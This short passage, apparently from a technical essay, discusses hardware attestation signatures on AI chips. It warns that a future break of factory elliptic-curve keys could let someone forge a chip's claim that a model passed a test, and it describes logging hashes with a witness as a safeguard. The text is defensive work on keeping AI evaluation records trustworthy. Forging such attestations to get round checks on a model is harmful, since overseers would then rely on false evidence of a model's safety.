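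Signatures from AI chips are harder to replace. Many of the chips that attest to the program they are running sign with elliptic-curve keys built in at the factory, and a developer cannot always change the signature method later. Someone who breaks that method in 2035 could forge a chip's statement that a model passed a test in 2027. An auditor who receives such a statement now should put its hash in a log the same day and have a witness store the log's head.
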